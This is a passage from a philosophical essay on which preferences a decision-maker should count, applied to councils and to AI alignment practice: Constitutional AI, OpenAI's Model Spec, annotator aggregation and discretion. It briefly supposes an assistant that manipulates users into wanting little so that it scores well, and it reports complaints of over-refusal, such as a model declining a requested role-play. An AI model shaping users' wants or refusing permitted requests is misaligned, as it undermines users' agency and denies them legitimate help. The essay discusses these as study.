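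A wish not to be outnumbered by one's neighbors wrongs nobody, so it passes Feinberg's harm test. It need not involve ill will, so it can pass Harsanyi's test too. Yet the resulting separation can do serious harm if, for example, the good schools and jobs are all in one group's part of town. The model itself does not include that harm, since the people in it care only about who lives near them.

Schelling also warned that one usually can't infer people's motives from the overall pattern. An official who saw a segregated town and concluded that its residents were bigots could be badly mistaken, and might discount their preferences for the wrong reason.

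Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can divide a town, not that real segregation usually arises this way. Schelling left out organized discrimination and differences in income, and accepted that the process he studied might rank third in importance behind them. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation as Americans practiced it.

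### Cultural pollution

In a later book, Kernohan (1998) applies the comparison with pollution to culture. He argues that an oppressive culture perpetuates false assumptions about who is entitled to what, and that this "cultural pollution" damages people's self-respect and their ability to know what is good for them. He thinks the damage is real even though it is diffuse and people don't notice it.

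Suppose most patients in a town slightly prefer a male surgeon. No single patient's preference keeps a woman from being hired. But if the hospital adds up these preferences when it hires, it may employ only men, and girls in the town may grow up thinking that surgery is not for them. A filter that judged each patient's preference separately would miss this harm, just as judging each car's exhaust separately would miss the harm from air pollution.

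Almost any common attitude could contribute to some harm of this kind. A widespread preference for confident speakers may hold back shy people, and admiration for large families may make childless couples feel like failures. If an official could discount every preference that might be part of such a pattern, few ordinary preferences would still count. McLeod and colleagues call a more general version of this difficulty the scope problem: how to limit what counts as harm enough to keep the harm principle liberal, without excluding real harms.

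Kernohan's comparison is weakest on measurement. Instruments can detect exhaust that nobody smells, but not damage to people's knowledge of their own good. If the people affected don't notice the damage, they can't confirm or deny it, so outsiders have little to check an official's claim against.

Even if Kernohan is right about the harm, it doesn't follow that officials should ignore people's preferences. He concludes that a liberal state must take a strong role in reforming the culture. Frank Cunningham, in a review that the publisher quotes, takes this to mean actively promoting an egalitarian ethic. A state could do that by arguing with people while still counting their preferences.

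### Three ways to handle school transfers

A council could respond to accumulative harm by discounting a whole class of preferences, assigning each preference a share of the harm, or leaving the preferences alone and limiting the result.

Suppose 100 families at a mixed school ask to move their children to other schools. Seventy mildly want more classmates like their own children, which is worth 1 unit to each family. Another 10 want the same thing more strongly, because each of their children is the only member of a small minority in their class, and for these families it is worth 4 units each. The remaining 20 want a shorter journey, which is worth 2 units to each family. For every 20 children who leave, the school loses a teacher, which makes the children who stay worse off by a total of 50 units.

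If officials judge each request separately and ignore effects too small to notice, they approve all 100. The families gain 150 units, but the school loses five teachers, at a cost of 250. The three remedies work as follows:

- **Discount the class:** officials give no weight to any wish for similar classmates and approve the other requests.
- **Assign shares:** officials divide the 250 units of harm among the 100 requests and approve only those worth more than 2.5 units.
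- **Limit the result:** officials count every preference in full but allow at most 19 transfers, starting with the families who want them most.

| Remedy | Who leaves | Gain | Loss to those who stay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 100 | 150 | 250 | −100 |
| Discount the class | 20 with long journeys | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Assign shares | Ten minority families | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Limit the result | Ten minority families and nine with long journeys | 58 | 0 | 58 |

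Discounting the class of preferences does badly because the school loses a teacher whatever the families' reasons for leaving. It also means refusing the ten minority families, who have the most at stake. Its main advantage is that officials don't need to know how many departures would make the school lose a teacher. But they do need to know why each family wants to leave, and a family that wants similar classmates can always say it wants a shorter journey.

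Shares give a better result, but they assign 2.5 units of harm to each of the ten families who leave, although ten departures do not harm the school. They also stop nine other families from leaving when that would have been harmless. Parfit rejected shares because of cases in which a person's help is unnecessary. Suppose four people are about to save 100 miners, and you can either join them or save ten other people by yourself. If you join, your share is 20 lives, so on the share view you should join. But the miners would have survived without your help, and the other ten people die because you joined.

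Kagan adds that an act's share of the total doesn't measure the difference the act makes. But when officials don't know how many other students will leave, 2.5 units is a sensible estimate of a transfer's effect even on his own reasoning, since each transfer has a 1 in 20 chance of causing the school a loss of 50 units. A school office can usually count transfers instead of guessing, however.

Limiting the result does best here partly because the officials know exactly when the school will lose a teacher. If they wrongly believed that it would take 30 departures to lose one, and allowed 29, the families would gain 78 units and the others would lose 50, for a net gain of 28, less than with shares. Officials must also choose nine of the 20 families with equally long journeys, perhaps by drawing lots. But nobody has to explain why they want to leave, and outsiders can check the limit by counting.

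Once there is a limit, filtering individual preferences does little to prevent the harm. The reason is what Venkatesh calls pre-emption, where someone else would do much the same thing if you didn't. If George the chemist turns down the weapons job, another chemist takes it. If a firm needs fewer permits under a cap on carbon emissions, other firms buy them. If officials reject one family's request because it is prejudiced, the place goes to the next family on the list, and 19 children still leave. A filter would change who gets the places, which still matters to anyone who thinks officials shouldn't reward prejudice.

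Cultural pollution is much harder to limit. A hospital can hire women as surgeons whatever its patients prefer, but a council cannot limit how many people assume that a surgeon will be a man.

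## Harm and offense judgments in the training of AI models

Russell imagined a robot that would add up everyone's utility before acting. Developers of AI models work less directly, by writing rules about which requests a model should refuse and training it on judgments about which of two responses is better or less harmful. An annotator who marks a joke as harmful is judging the joke, not deciding how much to count the wishes of people who enjoy such jokes. The judgment still affects those people, because the finished model will tell fewer such jokes.

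### Helpful, honest and harmless

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called an AI system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Much of the industry now uses these three words to describe a well-behaved assistant. Under "harmless", they wrote first that the system should not be offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext, and then that it should politely refuse dangerous requests, such as one for help building a bomb. The word therefore covers both harm and offense, which Feinberg treated under separate principles with different tests. Askell and colleagues added that people and cultures differ about what is harmful, and that whoever deploys a system is responsible for the definition.

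*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how Anthropic collected judgments of harm for a 2022 project. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses and then picked the more harmful of two responses. The researchers mostly let them interpret "harmful" "as they see fit", hoping that varied interpretations would be an advantage.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the crowdworkers' judgments of harm with a four-step method in which a model applies a short list of written principles.

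1. Researchers give a model trained only to be helpful a prompt meant to provoke a bad response. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model names an app for doing it.
2. They ask the model to identify ways in which its response is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and then to rewrite it without those faults. They repeat this with principles drawn at random, and train a model on the final versions.
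3. The new model writes pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and an AI model picks the better one in each pair according to one of the principles.
4. The researchers combine these picks with human judgments of helpfulness to fit a reward model, which they use to train the assistant further.

The seven adjectives in the second step fit different theories. "Dangerous" fits the harm principle, "toxic" the offense principle, and "unethical" legal moralism. Any one fault is enough for a rewrite, so the model could change a story on the grounds that it was immoral, even if it harmed and offended nobody. In the wifi example, the model's critique was that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. Most of the competing theories would accept that as a reason.

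Bai and colleagues argued that outsiders can read a short list of principles, but nobody can summarize tens of thousands of annotators' labels. Defenders of narrow rules also want standards that outsiders can read. But a short list can still use broad words, which give the model applying it a lot of discretion. The researchers could have asked only whether a response would help someone harm another person. They admitted choosing their ten or so principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought a larger group should rewrite them.

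One principle in the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 required the model to choose the response that a non-Western audience would be least likely to view as "harmful or offensive". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, quote it as an example of how little room such lists of principles leave for different perspectives. Simester and von Hirsch would object that it counts offense whether or not people have good reasons for it. It also requires the model to guess the reaction of several billion people who often disagree with each other.

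Chalkidis examined public documents about six families of models from five companies and found that the developers of all six aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. In a footnote, Chalkidis compares harmlessness to Mill's harm principle, expanded to cover harm to oneself. Chalkidis describes harmlessness as broader still, since developers also use it against offensive language, sexual content and models that pretend to be human, and even to promote politeness.

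The comparison is also loose because Mill wanted to limit coercion, and a model that declines to write an insult doesn't stop the user from writing one. Mill thought people were free to avoid someone whose conduct they disliked, and he would hardly have required them to help with that conduct. A broad rule is therefore easier to defend for an AI model than for the criminal law, at least while people can easily get help elsewhere.

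### What OpenAI tells its models to refuse

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out rules for how its models should behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. That description doesn't mention offense, but another value, care, includes following relevant social norms, which often forbid giving offense. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

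An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated October 2025, had no single test for harm or offense. Each rule had a level of authority that determined who could change it.

| Content | Level of authority | Could a user change the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs and other demeaning content about protected groups | Root | No, but the model could discuss such content for education |
| Erotica and extreme gore | System | No, but the rule had exceptions for art, science and news |
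| Gratuitous abuse of an individual | User | Yes, by asking for it |
| Swearing | Guideline | Yes, even without saying so directly |

The possibility of offending the user was therefore not enough reason for the model to refuse. If a short, balding professor asked for a roast, the model was supposed to write one. Feinberg would agree, since the professor chose to hear the insults.

OpenAI treated demeaning content differently. If a user asked for a roommate ad that said "no white people", the model was to write the ad without the exclusion, but it was to write an ad that said "no parents" as requested. A white person and a parent looking for a room would lose the same thing. The rule depends on which group the ad excludes, so it is closer to Hellman's test for demeaning treatment than to a test of how much someone loses or how offended they feel.

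The rule on erotica is harder to explain. A user who asks for an explicit story about two adults on a train isn't offended by it, and the characters don't exist. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to allow such material in age-appropriate contexts, so protecting children was probably part of the reason. The company may also have been protecting itself, since one of the document's three stated goals was to shield it from legal and reputational harm. A company that refuses a request because outsiders would be scandalized to hear about it gives weight to bare-knowledge offense, as does a council that counts the 200 people who have only heard about the flag burning.

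OpenAI has tried to keep moral disapproval out of its rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it insists that the user first justify the business ethically. OpenAI says that if models followed OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Because it expects AI to become a basic technology like the internet, it says it imposes fixed rules only where it thinks they are necessary for almost everyone. Most of these rules concern catastrophes, direct physical harm and breaking the law.

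OpenAI is more protective than Mill about harm to the user. One aim of the October 2025 Model Spec was to prevent "serious harm to users or others", and it gave instructions for self-harm as an example of what a model should not provide. Other rules only required warnings. If a model saw on video that the user was working under unsteady scaffolding, it was supposed to speak up. If someone was lingering outside the user's home at night, it was supposed to suggest calling the emergency services, not call the police itself. Mill allowed people to warn each other in this way. Withholding information for the user's own good is paternalistic, but a model often can't tell a curious adult from someone in crisis. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) describes additional principles for users aged 13 to 17, and Mill also made an exception for children.

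### Who judges the responses

Rules like these leave many cases undecided. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers in different studies may disagree about whether the same prompt is harmful. In one of their examples, a model refuses to write a post promoting military aggression, and the user then asks for a post encouraging people to build a strong national defense. An annotator who sees only the second request will probably think it harmless, while one who has read the whole conversation may suspect that the user still wants the first post.

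Annotators also differ in background. Chalkidis reports that OpenAI hired 40 contractors for a 2022 project, 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's crowdworkers that year all lived in the United States, and 68% were white. So the two companies could have collected different judgments about the same joke even if every annotator was careful and sincere. Neither set of figures measures how much the judgments differed. The companies' later documents contain much less information about annotators.

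OpenAI also selected its contractors partly for how well they agreed with the researchers about sensitive content and which responses were better. This makes the labels more consistent, but it removes some disagreement before anyone combines the labels. If the researchers overlook a certain kind of insult, a contractor who notices it may look less accurate and be less likely to get the job. Anthropic did not screen its crowdworkers for agreement.

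### Averages and majorities

Developers combine conflicting judgments in two main ways. Fitting a reward model to all the comparisons averages them, roughly as the Borda rule does. But Halpern and colleagues say that many developers first replace the annotators' separate judgments with the majority's choice. That produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

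Suppose 100 annotators compare a story that mocks a small religious sect, a plain story and a refusal to write anything. Those who object to the mockery rank the plain story first, the refusal second and the mocking story last. The others prefer the mocking story, then the plain one, then the refusal.

| Annotators who object | Average score of the mocking story | Average score of the plain story | First by average | First by majority |
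|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 55% | Mocking story | Mocking story |
| 40 | 60% | 70% | Plain story | Mocking story |
| 60 | 40% | 80% | Plain story | Plain story |

With 40 objectors, averaging favors the plain story because hardly anyone dislikes it. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to favor such compromises over responses that divide people, and that critics think this makes the results bland. Averaging ranks the plain story first only if more than a third of the annotators object to the mocking one. If only members of the sect object, and they are 10% of the annotators, both methods rank the mocking story first. Recruiting annotators in proportion to the population would not change this for a small group.

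Training can then magnify a modest majority. Suppose there are only two stories, the model is equally likely to write either at first, and 60% of annotators prefer the mocking one. The odds in its favor are then 1.5 to 1. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues analyze, training raises these odds to the power β, which measures how strongly developers push the model toward high scores. If β is 5, the model writes the mocking story 88% of the time. If β is 10, it does so 98% of the time and writes the story that 40% of annotators prefer only 2% of the time.

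### Judgments of harm are not wants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the mistake comes before the choice of a voting rule, in treating annotators' judgments as their preferences. An annotator who picks the less harmful response is judging which one better meets a standard, and may enjoy the other more, just as a dog show judge need not pick the dog she would like to take home. The sum of such judgments does not measure how well off people are, so the usual utilitarian reason for adding up preferences does not apply.

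One example is a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Developers can estimate how much immediate enjoyment it would provide by asking users whether they would enjoy it and adding up the answers. But even if most users say yes, that doesn't settle whether the model should copy other people's work, and developers might reasonably give copyright holders a veto.

Most annotators may miss the same harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention sexually demeaning images and antisemitic tropes as examples. If most annotators don't recognize a trope, a majority vote labels it harmless, and the model will learn to repeat it. They suggest choosing annotators from the people a response would affect most, partly because these people tend to know more about the harm. Where annotators disagree sharply, developers might give all the weight to the one with the strongest objection.

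Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that a harmless response doesn't become harmful because more people call it harmful, but counting judgments can still provide useful evidence. If 11 annotators judge a response independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance of recognizing a coded insult in the response, the majority will recognize it only about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one annotator. Majority voting is therefore reasonable for threats that most people recognize, but unreliable for insults that mainly their targets understand.

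Deferring to the strongest objection gives control to the most easily offended annotator, or to one who exaggerates. Deferring to the people most affected is safer, but developers then have to decide who those people are. For a caricature of a religious leader, they might choose believers, former believers or the cartoonists whose work a model would refuse to imitate, and get a different answer each time.

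### What people ask AI to refuse

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people want from AI models when they don't have to choose between two responses. They analyzed a survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. One researcher sorted all the answers by the values people mentioned.

About 21% of the respondents wanted the AI to keep people safe from danger, for example by not helping terrorists or encouraging self-harm, 22% wanted politeness, and 12% asked for fairness or no discrimination. Guardrails, or limits on what the AI will say or do, were mentioned by 11%. Of these, 65% wanted guardrails, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. People who rejected them complained of censorship, "watered down" answers and too much concern for other people's feelings. One respondent wanted to practice coming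 out to a transphobic parent, but a model refused to play the parent.

The survey's categories partly explain why people seemed to agree about harm and disagree only about offense. Nobody opposed keeping people safe, but the researchers put complaints about censorship and political correctness under guardrails, so someone who thought safety rules went too far would appear there and not as an opponent of safety. Sorting the answers also required judgment. When a second researcher independently sorted a tenth of them, the two researchers reached only moderate agreement (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

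Men who mentioned guardrails were about 26 percentage points less likely than other respondents to favor them outright. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people with mixed feelings, and the analysis was exploratory. The answers also show only what came to mind first, so the 89% who didn't mention guardrails may still have views about them.

Many respondents wanted rules with exceptions. One wrote that the AI should not use abusive language "unless expressly requested", which is close to OpenAI's rule about roasts. Annotators can't state a condition like that by choosing between two responses, because they see only one case at a time.

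Developers have also asked the public about their rules. With the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and proposed rules. It said these studies had led to some changes but did not yet reflect a broad range of views. Anthropic helped run a project in which members of the public contributed principles for a constitution, though Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that all participants were from the United States. Chalkidis thinks this project is probably why Anthropic added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution.

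The companies still make the final decisions. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from different parts of the company approves the final text. A user who thinks a refusal is censorship can send feedback but has no vote.

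## What narrow rules leave in and take out

The table below applies four rules separately to seven wishes. The rules are based on harm, offense, rights and ill will. The harm and offense rules combine the admission and exclusion readings. A wish to restrict someone counts only if it rests on harm, or on serious offense that people can't easily avoid, and other wishes count unless satisfying them would cause either. The rights rule excludes wishes that people could satisfy only by violating someone's rights, and the ill-will rule is Harsanyi's. The table applies all four rules as if only people mattered.

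| Wish | Harm | Offense | Rights | Ill will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ban a neighbor's private worship, to save his soul | Out | Out | Out | In |
| To enjoy seeing a rival lose fairly | In | In | In | Out |
| To give way to one's husband in everything | In | In | In | In |
| To smoke in a shared office | Out | Out | Disputed | In |
| To buy the cheapest eggs, however the hens live | In | In | In | In |
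| For a burglar to suffer in prison because he deserves it | Out | Out | Disputed | Disputed |
| To ban logging in a public forest one will never visit | Out | Out | In | In |

Harsanyi's rule differs from the others on the first two wishes because it depends only on motive, and the person who wants to ban the worship means well.

The rights rule can't settle the smoker's case until someone decides who has a right to the air, or the burglar's until someone decides which rights he has forfeited. The burglar's case is also a problem for Harsanyi, who excluded preferences based on resentment, because someone may calmly believe that justice requires wrongdoers to suffer, and that is not obviously ill will.

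The harm and offense rules treat the forest lover the same as the person who wants to ban private worship. Both want to stop something that happens out of their sight and doesn't set back their own interests. The rights rule treats them differently, because people have a right to worship but nobody has a right to log a public forest.

### Wishes shaped by deprivation

In an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, a wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and considers her own interests less important than his. He does not defer to her about anything. All four rules count her wish to defer to him.

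Such a wish may result from the inequality it accepts. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster called preferences like this adaptive. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who keeps the grapes from the fox counts no loss, because the fox no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he expected not to get them, so his preferences can hardly justify keeping them from him.

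Deprivation can also weaken the desires people still have. Sen (1985) argued in *The Standard of Living* that the downtrodden lack the courage to desire what luckier people desire "with easy confidence". Suppose a town has ten places on a training course. Ten men value a place at 6 units each. Ten women, who expect no employer to hire them, value one at only 2 each, but would value it at 6 if they expected to find work. If we add up the preferences, the men get every place, and none of the four rules changes this.

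Dropping the women's preferences because they are adaptive would make things worse by reducing their 2 units to zero. A filter can only remove preferences, and the women's problem is that they want too little. A filter would help only where people have come to want something bad for them, as when the wife supports a law giving husbands control of family property.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some preferences are a bad basis for policy. She wants governments to secure a list of central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be certain things, even for people who don't now want them. She admits that this goes against many women's preferences about their own lives. She responds to the charge of paternalism partly by saying that people would not have to use the opportunities.

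One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with an abusive husband. In Nussbaum's account, Vasanti seems to have thought that abuse was painful but part of women's lot. She eventually left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Her later judgment is good evidence that her earlier acceptance was a poor guide to what she would value. But an official could not have known that she would change her mind.

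The philosopher Uma Narayan describes a community of women in India, the Sufi Pirzadi, who live in seclusion at home and are expected to veil in public. They know this limits their education and movement, but they value the propriety and social standing it gives them. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Marilyn Friedman similarly thinks a woman could reflect enough on staying in an abusive relationship for the choice to be her own. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would wholly deny that adaptive preferences matter.

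Defenders of narrow rules can therefore reasonably reply that counting the wife's wish is safer than letting officials decide which wives have been duped, and that the council can still pay for a women's shelter. Sen accepted that desires are useful evidence of what people value, although he denied that their strength could be the basis for valuing things. But a council goes beyond adding up filtered preferences if it opens a shelter few women have asked for, or gives women training places that would go to men under that sum.

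AI systems can also shape what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has changed their wants to suit itself. An assistant that taught its users to expect very little could score well by that standard, and a filter aimed at harm to others or ill will might remove none of their preferences.

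### False beliefs and missing voices

Suppose a man wants to keep drinking from his own well because he doesn't know it is contaminated. All four rules count his wish. Harsanyi's separate correction for ignorance would change it. Chang notes that Harsanyi wanted to count only what he called people's true preferences. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise treats preferences as evidence about how AI systems should behave, not as the final standard, partly because misinformation can distort them.

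The harm rule catches some mistakes. If a resident says that a new mosque would flood his street, the council can ask for evidence before it counts his objection. But the rule gives the council no reason to check beliefs that affect only the person who holds them, such as a man's belief about the water in his own well. Correcting such beliefs is less dangerous than correcting people's values, because the council can test the well, tell the man the result and ask him again what he wants.

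The council can't ask the hens what they prefer, so their interests enter the total only if some people care about them, and narrow rules may exclude those people's concern. A wish to ban cages is a wish to restrict farmers, so the harm rule drops it unless harm to animals counts. Dworkin's rule against external preferences would probably drop it too, because the person who holds it wants someone else to benefit. The total would then include the shoppers' indifference to the hens but not other people's concern for them.

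One could extend the harm rule to animals. On McLeod and colleagues' definition, a cage can harm a hen just as captivity harms a jaguar. Extending the rule would reverse the result in the table, since the council would drop the wish for eggs from caged hens and count objections to the cages. But the total would still leave out the stakes of the hens and of people not yet born, so someone would have to estimate and add them.

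### Taking out conscience along with prejudice

Dworkin's rule can remove a great deal because it covers every preference about other people. He considered an ascetic who wants less of some good so that others can have more. In a passage that Chang quotes, Dworkin called this preference "parasitic upon external preferences" and said it should not count.

Chang objects that a planner who followed this advice would have a reason to make the ascetic consume more. The same goes for people who recycle out of conviction. Suppose 100 environmentalists each give up 3 units of leisure to recycle and get 5 units of satisfaction from doing what they believe is right. Leaving aside any benefit to others, they gain a net 200 units. If the council ignores satisfaction that comes from moral beliefs, it counts their recycling as a loss of 300 units. It would then have a reason to stop them, by force if that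 took few enough resources.

Dworkin surely didn't intend this. Chang also quotes an economist's remark that nobody estimating the demand for fish ever left out Catholics on the grounds that they ate it from a sense of duty. Chang would count moral beliefs when they shape what people want for their own lives, but not when people want to impose them on others. The ascetic's simple meals and the environmentalists' recycling would then count.

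This solution doesn't obviously help the forest lover, who wants to stop other people from logging. It also doesn't help a rich voter who wants higher taxes on everyone with a large income because he thinks the present distribution is unjust, or a worker who wants people in another trade to have sick pay. The harm rule would count the voter's wish only if leaving people poor harms them, and whether it does depends on a disputed theory of justice. Harsanyi's rule handles all three people better, since none of them wishes anyone ill.

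Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, gives a different reason for leaving such wishes out. A person might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to an important boost to their career, without thinking that saving the forest would do more for their well-being. A council that is adding up well-being can therefore leave out the wish to save the forest without calling it wicked or meddlesome.

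Sobel's cake example shows why counting moral preferences as part of well-being can be unfair. Iago wants a whole cake. Desdemona would gladly eat it all if it would otherwise go to waste, but she wants to divide it equally because that is fair. Splitting the difference between their wishes gives Iago three-quarters. If Desdemona thinks morality requires this kind of compromise, she now wants him to have three-quarters, so splitting the difference again gives him seven-eighths, then fifteen-sixteenths, and so on until she has almost none. Leaving out her moral preference avoids this, because both then want the whole cake and each gets half.

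But Sobel does not conclude that moral preferences should count for nothing. He asks why well-being should be the only thing that counts if it leaves out much of what matters to people. Welfarists say they let people decide what is good for them, yet they themselves decide which of people's concerns to consider. Sobel compares them to a waiter who takes an order for a salad, asks what the customer would want if health didn't matter, and then brings ice cream.

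Removing only moral preferences would still leave some that aren't about a person's own well-being, because people also care about their teams, departments and countries beyond any benefit to themselves. Sobel imagines wanting to maximize the well-being of everyone named David, which would be neither a moral aim nor part of his own good.

Sobel's alternative, the autonomy principle, lets well-informed people choose where to put their weight once they know how the decision-maker will combine it with everyone else's. Desdemona could ask for the cake, and the forest lover could support the forest. This deals well with the complaint that filters remove too much. But the thousand people in the prejudiced town could put their weight behind expelling the ten, so the council would still need some protection against prejudice. Sobel also acknowledges that people might misstate what they want to get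 a better result.

### Could the excluded accept the rule?

Narrow rules are appealing partly because it seems possible to justify them to everyone, including those whose preferences they exclude. This is fairly easy with the smoker, who also has to breathe other people's smoke. It is harder with the person who wants to ban his neighbor's worship, but the council can tell him that it has not judged his religion to be false and that the same rule protects his own worship.

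He might reply that the neighbor's worship leads to damnation, the worst harm imaginable, and that the council has treated it as no harm at all. The council's best answer is that it doesn't count harms for which nobody can produce public evidence, whichever religion predicts them. He could accept this as a fair way for people who disagree to live together, without changing his mind about the neighbor's soul. He could also refuse, so a rule that protects the neighbor can't depend on his agreement.

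The forest lover has a stronger complaint. The harm rule excludes her wish because logging does not harm her, but she never claimed that it did. If the council answers that people should not use the law to interfere in other people's lives, she can reply that the forest is public and partly hers. A rule is therefore hardest to justify to people it excludes only when stretched beyond its original purpose.

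A good justification for a rule also doesn't settle who may choose it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that because reasonable people disagree deeply about norms, the constraints built into an AI system may give some people illegitimate authority over others. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that it is used rightfully. It gives the example of social media companies, which faced a crisis of trust even though their systems had improved, as people asked why a handful of firms should control online speech. With a narrow rule, the designer makes fewer decisions for other people, but they may still object that they had no say in the rule.

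### A short rule or a precise one

A rule can be short without being narrow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers behind Constitutional AI compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly that a model should do what is "good for humanity". The model trained on that principle was fairly well aligned and detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human feedback, but more specific principles gave the researchers more control over particular kinds of behavior.

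The general principle may therefore work well on average, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting how the model will treat the forest lover's wish or the smoker's. "Do not count wishes whose satisfaction would harm others" makes prediction easier, though officials still have to decide what harm is. "Do not count wishes to smoke in a room that other people have to use" leaves much less to decide, but it doesn't cover wishes to burn incense in the same room.

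*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off more generally. Someone applying a list of principles has to use discretion when the principles conflict and when none of them favors either response. Adding principles may leave fewer cases uncovered, but will probably produce more conflicts. Making principles more specific may do the reverse.

One study measured discretion by having the AI model GPT-4o apply 21 principles, one at a time, to pairs of responses in two collections of human judgments about safety. The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. When at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it, human annotators chose the other response 28.9% of the time in one collection and 14.4% in the other.

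These figures show that a published list can be a poor guide to the judgments used in training. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly concludes from this research that the principles people write down can differ significantly from those they enforce. The figures don't show that annotators disobeyed their instructions, because the 21 principles came from a separate project. GPT-4o may also have misread some principles or responses.

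Precise wording alone won't close that gap. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that even carefully drafted rules become ambiguous in new situations. Courts limit the discretion this gives judges by ranking some laws above others, following earlier decisions and using shared methods of interpretation. A council could likewise publish its rulings on smoke and incense and follow them in later cases.

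Making a rule longer and more precise shifts discretion from the person who applies it to the person who drafts it. The drafter's choices are usually easier to challenge, because people can read them before anyone applies the rule. An official who applies a short, vague rule makes a new choice in each case, often without having to explain it.

### A filter or a few fixed limits

Dworkin had a practical reason for preferring rights to a filter. As Chang explains, votes don't show how much of a person's preference is about their own life and how much is about other people's. Rights can rule out decisions that probably came from prejudice or moral disapproval, without anyone examining each voter's reasons.

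Three fixed limits would deal with several of the wishes in the table: no bans on private worship, no smoking in shared offices, and a maximum sentence for burglary. The council could then count everyone's preferences, including the forest lover's and the ascetic's, without asking about their motives. It could also reserve half the training places for women or set a minimum standard for the hens' living conditions, which a filter can't do. These two measures would protect women who have learned to want too little and animals that can't tell the council what they want.

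Choosing the limits still takes moral judgment. Whoever sets the minimum standard for hens decides how much hens matter, just as a filter's designer decides whose wishes matter. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would replace aggregated preferences with a fixed floor for AI behavior. It answers the objection that this imposes alien standards by saying that the floor reflects what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would want to encounter. But someone has to judge what those aspirations are, as with Harsanyi's true preferences. The advantage of a few limits is that people can see which ones the designer chose and check whether a decision respects them.

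The main weakness of narrow rules is that prejudice can still influence every decision they permit, such as who gets a shop on the main square. Goodin therefore thinks it premature to turn to rights before trying to filter preferences. But filtering preferences requires knowing why residents object to the shop, and residents who understood the filter could all claim that their objection was about parking.
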